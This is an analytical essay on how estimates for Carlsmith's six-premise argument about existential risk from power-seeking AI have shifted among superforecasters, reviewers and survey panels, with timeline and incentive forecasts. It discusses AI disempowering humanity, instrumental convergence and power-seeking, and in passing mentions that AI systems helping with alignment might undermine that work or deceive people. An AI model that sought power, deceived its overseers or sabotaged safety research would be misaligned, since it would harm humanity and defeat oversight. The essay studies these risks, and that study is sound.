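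The May median used each person's last forecast, so it may include people who finished in autumn 2022 and did not return in the spring, and who therefore could not have taken GPT-4 into account. The published table also has no median for the end of the autumn discussion, so we can't separate the effect of that discussion from the effect of the final round. Even a clear change in the final round would not have proved that GPT-4 was the cause, because the forecasters had also had several more months to think.

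The panel's figures are therefore weak evidence that language models made advanced AI seem closer, and no evidence that progress in AI made the forecasters more optimistic about keeping control.

### The panel and Carlsmith

The May medians differ from Carlsmith's 2021 estimates on every premise, and not always in the direction that the overall totals would suggest:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel, May 2023 | Panel's figure as a multiple of Carlsmith's |
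|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |

The panel's figures for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Its figures for the other three premises multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. Combining the panel's 42% with Carlsmith's 25% would put the overall risk at about 10%, double Carlsmith's original estimate.

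The Disempowerment premise accounts for the largest share of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the panel's. If Carlsmith used the panel's 5% for that premise and kept his other figures, the product of his estimates would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. If he instead changed only Alignment Difficulty, to the panel's 58%, the product would rise to 7.4%.

In September, the panel's medians were above Carlsmith's estimates for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, and below them for the other three premises. By May, all six medians had moved further from his estimates. This is surprising because the superforecasters, like the earlier reviewers, were working from a report that contained those estimates. Yet their stated overall risk moved closer to his, from 0.3% to 1%. Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat in response to the panel.

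Some summaries get the panel's view of alignment backwards. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted beneath Carlsmith's account of the results, stated that the panel rated Alignment Difficulty lower than he did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out the mistake three days later. Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, last edited in January 2026, makes a similar error. It gives the panel's median for Alignment Difficulty as 25% and concludes that the superforecasters were more optimistic than Carlsmith about solving alignment.

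The correct figure is 58%, and even the September median was 50%. None of the six premise medians in the Longterm Wiki article matches either column of Good Judgment's table, although the article cites Carlsmith's post as its source. The mistake changes the apparent reason for the panel's low overall estimate. The superforecasters thought the premise more likely to be true than false, but a reader who believed the 25% would think they expected researchers to make AI safe.

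### The questions about AGI

The second part of the project had four questions about AGI, separate from Carlsmith's premises. The May 2023 medians were:

| Question | Panel's median |
|---|---|
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2043? | 12% |
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2070? | 40% |
| Will AGI exist by 1 January 2100? | 60% |
| If AGI exists by 2070, will loss of control over it cause an existential catastrophe by 2200? | 6% |

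There are no September answers to these questions, so they can't show whether the panel's expectations about AGI changed. They do allow a comparison with the FTX Future Fund, which had based its prize contest on almost the same claims. Beckstead and colleagues put AGI by 2043 at 20%, AGI by 2100 at 60%, and the risk of catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070 at 15%. The panel agreed with them about 2100 but thought AGI by 2043 was less likely. The fund had offered $500,000 for an argument that would lower its 15% risk estimate to 7%, and the panel's median estimate was below 7%.

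The prize announcement may also help explain why the panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 and AGI only 40%. The fund set a very high bar for AGI. It asked readers to imagine a world in which AI can do any job a human can do, including running whole companies, for $25 an hour or less, and it counted AI systems as AGI if they transformed the world as profoundly as that would. The bar for APS systems is much lower, so if the superforecasters had the fund's definition in mind, they should have expected APS systems to arrive much earlier than AGI.

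The 6% is an estimate of a different risk from the one in Carlsmith's argument. It assumes that AGI arrives, whereas the panel's 1% includes the possibility that nobody builds APS systems. Multiplying 40% by 6% removes that difference and gives roughly 2.4%. This is still more than double the 1%, but the AGI question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe and covers any loss of control over AGI, whether or not all six of Carlsmith's premises are true.

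## Have Carlsmith and the reviewers changed their estimates since?

Carlsmith has at least doubled his overall estimate since April 2021 and has said roughly which premises account for the increase. None of the twelve reviewers appears to have published a second set of figures. Three have changed their timelines, and the most worried and most sceptical reviewers have both restated their positions at length.

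### Carlsmith before ChatGPT

Carlsmith had doubled his overall estimate by March 2022. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave at Harvard that month, he said he had adjusted his numbers upwards, "especially for premises two through five", and was now somewhere above 10%. He added the same figure to his report that May. ChatGPT came out eight months after the talk, so it can't have prompted the change.

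The talk is the closest he has come to saying which premises moved. Premises two to five run from Incentives to Disempowerment, and his 2021 figures for those four multiply to 8.3%. If he left Timelines at 65% and Catastrophe at 95%, the four must multiply to at least 16.2% for the total to reach 10%. Spreading the increase evenly gives one possible set:

| Premise | April 2021 | An even increase that reaches 10% |
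|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 80% | 95% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 47% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 77% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 47% |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, and Carlsmith never gave such figures. He told the audience that he hadn't "really pinned down" his current estimates, so he may not have had six new numbers. But the table shows that he could have doubled the total without changing his estimate for any one premise by much.

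Part of the rise may be a correction for the number of premises rather than a changed view of AI. In the same passage of the talk, Carlsmith worried that an argument with many premises biases the answer downwards, because people reluctant to be confident about any single premise get a low total when they multiply their probabilities.

The change seems larger than the usual variation in Carlsmith's estimate. In 2021 his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10%, and "above 10%" is outside that range. He still called the estimate unstable and said that in some moods he could reach 40% or more.

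Carlsmith announced the increase without arguing for it, but two of his answers to the audience suggest possible reasons. He was disturbed by how much his reviewers disagreed, with some giving estimates of 70% or 80%, and said he was "hazily" taking their views into account. He had also lost some faith in warning shots. People who worked on preventing pandemics had told him they were disappointed with governments' response to Covid-19, and he feared a similar response to AI. His best guess was that the world would see the problem coming and carry on anyway. That outlook fits a higher figure for High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment, though he didn't make that connection.

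### What GPT-4 changed

In May 2023 Carlsmith wrote an essay about how the new language models had affected him. He reported that his gut had "updated" when he tried them, even though he had expected language models to improve quickly and was not very surprised in his explicit beliefs. Part of him had still treated the whole subject as unreal. That part had always been more sceptical about catastrophe, and he now gave it less weight. He did not attach a new probability to this change.

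The essay also sets a limit on how likely anyone should think it is that their estimate will rise by a given amount. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% but thinks there is a 60% chance that they will raise it to 10% after seeing the next generation of models. Even if their estimate fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 6%, so they should already be at 6% or more. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double.

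Carlsmith allowed that some people should still expect to become more worried for a while if the danger depends on something likely but uncertain, such as the arrival of advanced AI by a given date. His own 2021 figures work this way. If APS systems arrive by 2070, the 65% he gave Timelines becomes 100% and his total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If they don't, the total falls to zero. Impressive models can raise his estimate by making that arrival seem more likely, but they can't take it from 5% past 10% unless he also raises his probability for a later premise.

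### Why the superforecasters moved him only slightly

Later in 2023 Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, toward the superforecasters, whose median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. He gave no figure for the adjustment.

He had three main reasons. He had read at least some of the forecasters' written arguments, and they hadn't moved him much. He wasn't sure how far to defer to bare numbers from forecasters whose track record is on much shorter-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does.

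The third reason depends on how surprising the panel's answer was. Suppose Carlsmith thought there was an 80% chance that superforecasters would give low numbers if his argument were sound, and a 95% chance if it were flawed. If he began with even odds that the argument was sound, their low numbers would lower his confidence only to 46%, because he would have expected low numbers either way. Carlsmith thinks he did expect low numbers, but he admits that he made no forecast beforehand, so nobody can check.

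He did accept that the panel's low numbers should make him less confident, since high numbers would have made him more so. He also grouped the panel's estimates with other evidence from outside his own reasoning, such as financial market prices and the views of academic economists, neither of which seemed to point to explosive growth from AI. And he weakened his first reason by conceding that good forecasters may be better at weighing familiar considerations than at finding new ones, in which case their skill wouldn't show in their written arguments.

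Carlsmith was especially unwilling to defer on the Catastrophe premise, because he sees it as a philosophical question. But disagreement on this premise explains little of the gap between his overall estimate and the panel's. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises the product of its medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is still a tenth of his 2021 estimate.

He also compared himself to the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who kept disagreeing with superforecasters after arguing with them. One participant replied that, in their group at least, "barely any arguing happened". If that was typical, the tournament is weaker evidence that superforecasters remain unworried after studying the case closely.

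### Carlsmith since then

Carlsmith's later statements are all about the overall risk, and they cover different things:

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 5% | All six premises are true by 2070 |
| March and May 2022 | Above 10% | The same |
| Book chapter, 2025 | Above 10% | AI permanently disempowers humanity against its will within his lifetime |
| November 2025 | "Double-digit" | The technology that AI companies are building destroys humanity's future, with no deadline |

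The chapter is a shortened version of the 2021 report for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. One of its editors is Thorstad, the reviewer with the lowest estimate. Carlsmith had already quoted the "greater than 10%" when he announced the chapter, well before the book appeared, so the figure is older than the publication date suggests. The conclusion gives his estimates of several premises in words. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible in his lifetime, and "quite plausible" that they will be hard to align. Those phrases are about as consistent with his 2021 figures as with higher ones.

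Carlsmith gave a new estimate in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he was joining an AI company to help design the character of its model, Claude. In it, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the future of the human species. Whatever he conceded to the superforecasters two years earlier, he still put the risk at 10% or more. But "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, and the claim includes catastrophes after 2070.

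He was also more pessimistic about alignment. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely, and working through the details had worried him more. He summarised the plan as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can align superintelligent systems without rapid, major advances in scientific understanding. Otherwise, they would have to rely on weaker AI systems to make those advances quickly. Researchers would struggle to check that work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it.

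This is the closest Carlsmith comes to a later statement about Alignment Difficulty, but readers can't convert it into a new estimate because he was writing about superintelligence, which is far more capable than a system needs to be to count as APS. Someone could become much more pessimistic about controlling superintelligence without changing their view of the first APS systems.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his move to Anthropic could distort his views, through the company's culture and his salary and shares. But he said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical Anthropic employee, and he kept the right to publish on AI without the company's approval, except about his work there.

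In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith argued that countries and companies should prepare to slow AI down if safety requires it. In one example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country races to superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first and 10% if both go slowly. He made up these numbers to illustrate a point about incentives, and they are not his estimates of the risk. The essay is also relevant to whether governments would respond to danger in time. He was fairly pessimistic about both national regulation and international agreements, though less so about national regulation, and he thought political will might change dramatically once AI began to transform the world.

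### Aschenbrenner's new timeline

Aschenbrenner's view of Timelines has changed more visibly than any other reviewer's. In 2021 he gave a 25% chance of APS systems by 2070, because he expected long-range planning to arrive well after human-level language models. In his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". AGI is a different milestone from APS systems, and "strikingly plausible" is not a numerical estimate. Still, someone who takes seriously the idea of AGI within three years can hardly give APS systems only a 25% chance by 2070.

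If Aschenbrenner now put the Timelines premise at 95% and kept his other figures, his overall estimate would rise from 0.5% to about 2%, still well below Carlsmith's original 5%.

It is less clear that he could keep those other figures. In 2021 he gave Disempowerment only 20%, but said he could see AI systems winning if one of them improved very suddenly. Very fast improvement became part of his main forecast in *Situational Awareness*, where he argued that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That would also leave less time to learn from safer systems, which he had counted on. He remained optimistic that researchers could solve alignment, partly because automated researchers could help, so he may have had reason to keep his estimates. He doesn't appear to have published new figures for the other five premises.

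Aschenbrenner may have raised his estimate by September 2022, when he co-wrote the FTX Future Fund's prize announcement. It put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrives by 2070, while his own 2021 figures imply about 2% if APS systems arrive by then. The fund's estimate is about seven times as high, but it is for a different question, and he may not have agreed with every estimate in a joint statement.

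### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their timelines more often than any other reviewers. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Since then the group has moved its dates later and then earlier again:

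| Published | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding, according to the group's model | The date from the *AI 2027* model | About 3 to 5 years later |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

The rows use different milestones. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second standard is more demanding, so the November revision is larger than the difference between the dates.

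*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gave later dates largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Progress so far seemed to fit a slower pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

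Kokotajlo's dates had started moving earlier again by the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

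The new evidence therefore contradicted the assumption that had pushed the dates back in 2025. Lifland and colleagues reran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the author.

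The November forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. That makes it easier to compare with the Timelines premise, which is only about feasibility. A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably count as an APS system, so anyone who expects one in 2027 should give Timelines a probability close to 100%.

Lifland gave that premise 65% in his review, so the change would raise the product of his six figures from 30% to at most 46%. Kokotajlo's product would rise from 44% to at most 57%, and he had already put the overall risk at 65% without relying on the product. In 2021 his median date for APS systems was 2030, and after all his revisions it is now only a few years from that.

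Shorter timelines could also make Alignment Difficulty more likely. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. These are strong judgements, but they are as consistent with the 75% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had each already given Alignment Difficulty in their reviews as with a higher estimate.

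Their published estimates of the overall risk are much older than their timelines. Kokotajlo told The New York Times in June 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. This is close to his 2021 estimate of 65%, but it has no 2070 deadline and includes harms short of an existential catastrophe. Lifland's latest traceable estimates, from his review, are 30% for Carlsmith's argument and about 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

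### Soares and Thorstad

The reviewers with the highest and lowest estimates still hold those positions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they called for an international ban.

The title is a conditional claim, and the overall risk also depends on whether somebody builds superintelligence. Soares's 2021 comments imply a similar conditional estimate, of about 90% once APS systems become feasible. The book sounds more certain, but it is about superintelligence, and he would presumably have been more certain about that in 2021 too. The book is therefore good evidence that he hasn't become less worried, but weak evidence that he has become more worried.

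Thorstad, at the other end, criticised Carlsmith's report in a 2023 blog series, *Exaggerating the Risks*, and then in a paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). In the paper, he set out the six premises as they appear in Carlsmith's chapter and attacked the support for Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Both premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all have reason to seek power.

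Thorstad separated three claims that people often confuse: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument requires the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it at humanity's expense. He thought that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking established the third claim, and he cited the behaviour of language models in support.

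Thorstad had already raised this objection in his 2021 review, where he asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and gave Alignment Difficulty a probability of only 0.1%. The paper gives fuller reasons for that figure but doesn't give a new estimate. Any new estimates wouldn't be comparable with the old ones anyway, because he now states the premises unconditionally.

He also listed some ways to resist the argument without pursuing them in the paper. One was to doubt that anyone could build systems by 2070 that are powerful enough to disempower humanity, and he cited his own earlier work among the sources for that doubt. Listing this doubt doesn't show that he has lowered the 75% he gave Timelines in 2021, since a system can qualify as an APS system without being nearly that powerful.

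### The remaining reviewers

Garfinkel, Nanda, Levinstein, Tarsney and Wallace do not appear to have published later estimates for the premises or the overall risk in Carlsmith's argument. Some have kept working on related subjects. Thorstad, for example, cites a 2025 work by Tarsney on whether misaligned systems would deceive people, but work on deception doesn't show whether Tarsney would still give Alignment Difficulty 50%. Readers can't tell whether the two anonymous reviewers have changed their estimates, because they can't match any later statement to the reviews.

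The five may have changed their views without saying so in print. In 2021, Wallace gave Timelines 10% and Garfinkel gave it 30%. Both figures would be hard to defend after the progress of the past five years, and the two may well have abandoned them.

### Has anyone estimated all six premises again?

Nobody appears to have published a complete new set of probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises between 2024 and 2026. The most recent full re-estimate is the superforecasters' medians from May 2023, and the panel's membership had changed by then. For individuals, the best evidence about which premises' estimates changed is Carlsmith's 2022 remark about premises two to five. Any claim that recent AI systems have raised or lowered people's estimates for a particular later premise is therefore an inference.

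The nearest substitute comes from an author on the Effective Altruism Forum who broke the question into eleven claims instead of six. Most of the claims are reasons to expect a good outcome, such as that researchers can solve superintelligence alignment or that an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity. In a first article, the author assigned each claim a probability and calculated a risk of about 37.5%. The author thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and considerations missing from the list. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, the author reported a fivefold increase, partly because of new probabilities for some of the claims.

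In the first article, the final adjustment divided the estimate by eleven. Relaxing that adjustment alone could have raised the estimate to 17.42% without changing any of the eleven probabilities.

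## How far have larger panels moved on timelines and incentives?

Larger panels expect more from AI than they did a few years ago, but they have not re-estimated Carlsmith's premises, because the organisers never asked about APS systems. The closest evidence on Timelines comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects, a 2022 tournament and a panel surveyed regularly since 2025. The new evidence on Incentives is mostly about how much people pay for AI.

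### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear weapons. They made forecasts, then refined them in teams over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on long-range questions participants earned credit for predicting other forecasters' answers.

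The question most like Timelines asked when "advanced AI" would exist. A single system had to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with judges trying to expose it as a machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts, though only nine AI experts answered. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' answers by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%.

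Teams that expected advanced AI early pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Those that expected it late thought this pattern might break down, and that further progress would then need breakthroughs.

After the tournament, the institute surveyed participants about AGI and got somewhat inconsistent answers. The 78 superforecasters who responded gave a median probability of 13% for AGI by 2070. About 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. The two extra years can hardly explain the difference. Some of the same people had also given a median probability of 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI exists. A modest change in wording evidently had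 a large effect on their answers, so any comparison between surveys needs caution.

### Which milestones arrived?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, compared them with the forecasts. Four concerned AI milestones. Three of these were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

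| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four outcomes, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The AI experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts over the superforecasters about AI progress. But the results are closely related, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four. Together they may count as little more evidence than a single result.

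Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple formula that extended existing trends. Participants also weren't generally pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert on the subject expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

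Forecasts of AI progress over shorter periods have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results and found four of the forecasts right or fairly close. The fifth, for a test of cybersecurity skills called Cybench, was 20 percentage points too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. The data therefore don't support the inference that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimate the danger. Readers can't settle who is right about the risk by picking the forecasters with the best recent scores.

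The misses are most relevant to Timelines. A superforecaster who thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely has good reason to expect other capabilities sooner too. But the Good Judgment panel already gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, and raising that to 100% would multiply its overall risk estimate by only 1.25. The results are much weaker evidence about whether people could regain control of a dangerous system, because a forecaster could badly misjudge the mathematics scores and still be right about how governments would respond.

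More of the tournament's questions fall due in 2030, which will allow a larger test of its forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, while the AI experts gave 9%.

### Asking the same people twice

In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI has also moved earlier, from 2061 in results published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. A different mix of respondents could also shift the median.

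The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to deal with this problem. It surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so, and can return to a question later. It first did so in LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

In the repeated question, panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists spread their probability across the levels, so someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

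Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times, nine months apart:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The average rose only slightly, although some participants moved quite far up or down. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups.

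This is better evidence of people changing their minds than the Good Judgment project offers, because twelve newcomers joined that project between its two sets of figures. But it re-estimates AI's impact, not Timelines. AI could have as much impact as electricity without anyone building a system that makes long-range plans or understands how to gain power over people. Someone might also have raised their answer because they expect businesses to adopt existing tools faster.

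### A forecast nearly overtaken within weeks

The same survey shows how quickly a forecast about AI can go out of date. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours.

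On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey began, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

Other LEAP forecasts have been less accurate. Todd (2026), a panel member, checked several of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

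Todd also describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. They gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

These misses give panelists reason to move their dates earlier, but they don't determine by how much. In spring 2026, the median expert still didn't expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate until 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

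### Three bars for advanced AI

In LEAP's eighth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panelists do agree, the median date for that agreement is 2050 according to the experts and 2047 according to the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance passes 50% only some years later.

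It is easy to line these figures up with earlier ones. Superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance in the survey after the 2022 tournament. The Good Judgment panel gave it 40% in May 2023. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters were at roughly 40% for 2047. That looks like a steady climb, but the definitions differ:

| Milestone | What would count | Superforecasters' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| APS system | Beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands the effects of gaining power | 80% by 2070 |
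| AGI, 2022 follow-up survey | Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation | 13% by 2070 |
| AGI, Good Judgment panel | Possibly the FTX Future Fund's definition: AI can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transforms the world as profoundly | 40% by 2070 |
| AGI, LEAP | A commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% by 2100; if so, 2047 |

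LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding than the Future Fund's because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than a human worker. An APS system can be much narrower than either kind of AGI, but it must beat the *best* humans at something, make plans and have strategic awareness, none of which LEAP's main definition requires. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so the LEAP figure is somewhat ambiguous.

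The first two AGI estimates show why the series shouldn't be read as a trend. The tournament's follow-up survey and the Good Judgment panel were only a few months apart and may have used nearly the same definition, yet one median was three times the other. GPT-4's release in between may have had some effect, but the participants were also different, and the follow-up survey involved no teamwork. If a change of panel and method can triple an estimate, the higher figure from 2026 is weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their minds about AGI.

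The answer to LEAP's question also depends on how people will vote. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about the definition for another five years should answer 2045. A similar problem affected an earlier LEAP survey, in which panelists estimated what share of the panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the results as the probability of rapid progress. A panelist who answers 25% may be quite sure that progress will be slower but expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute has since corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

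Comparing groups within the same project avoids some of these difficulties, because everyone answered the same question. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts did. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, so the comparison with 2022 isn't exact, but superforecasters no longer stand out as the group expecting advanced AI latest.

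### Surveys since the spring

LEAP's next two surveys did not cover AGI again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The tenth survey, which closed on 7 July, was about AI's benefits.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Support for a slowdown doesn't show when researchers expect APS systems to arrive. A researcher might want one because they think APS systems are close, or because even a small chance of disaster in 2060 seems too high.

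Lifland and colleagues, a small team that had long expected advanced AI early, made the sharpest revision of the autumn when they moved their forecast to 2027. LEAP's panelists last gave AGI dates in May, before METR published the estimate of faster progress that led to this revision.

### Did demand for agents change Incentives?

Estimates for the incentives premise had little room to rise. Carlsmith started at 80%, and raising that to 100% would increase his overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%. The Good Judgment panel finished at 90%, and raising that to 100% would increase the product of its premise estimates by about a tenth. The premise matters more for reviewers who doubted it, such as Nanda, who gave it 50%. Raising that to 100% would double his overall estimate from 9% to 18%.

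The Incentives premise has two known revisions. Carlsmith had raised his estimate by March 2022, and the Good Judgment panel's median rose from 85% to 90% between September 2022 and May 2023. Both came well before AI agents became a large business, so commercial demand for agents cannot explain them.

That demand has since grown very quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks over many steps, had exploded in popularity. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up access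 for a month.

Forecasters have used such figures mainly to predict *when* AI will reach a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding, though they preferred one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Both methods are relevant to the Timelines premise.

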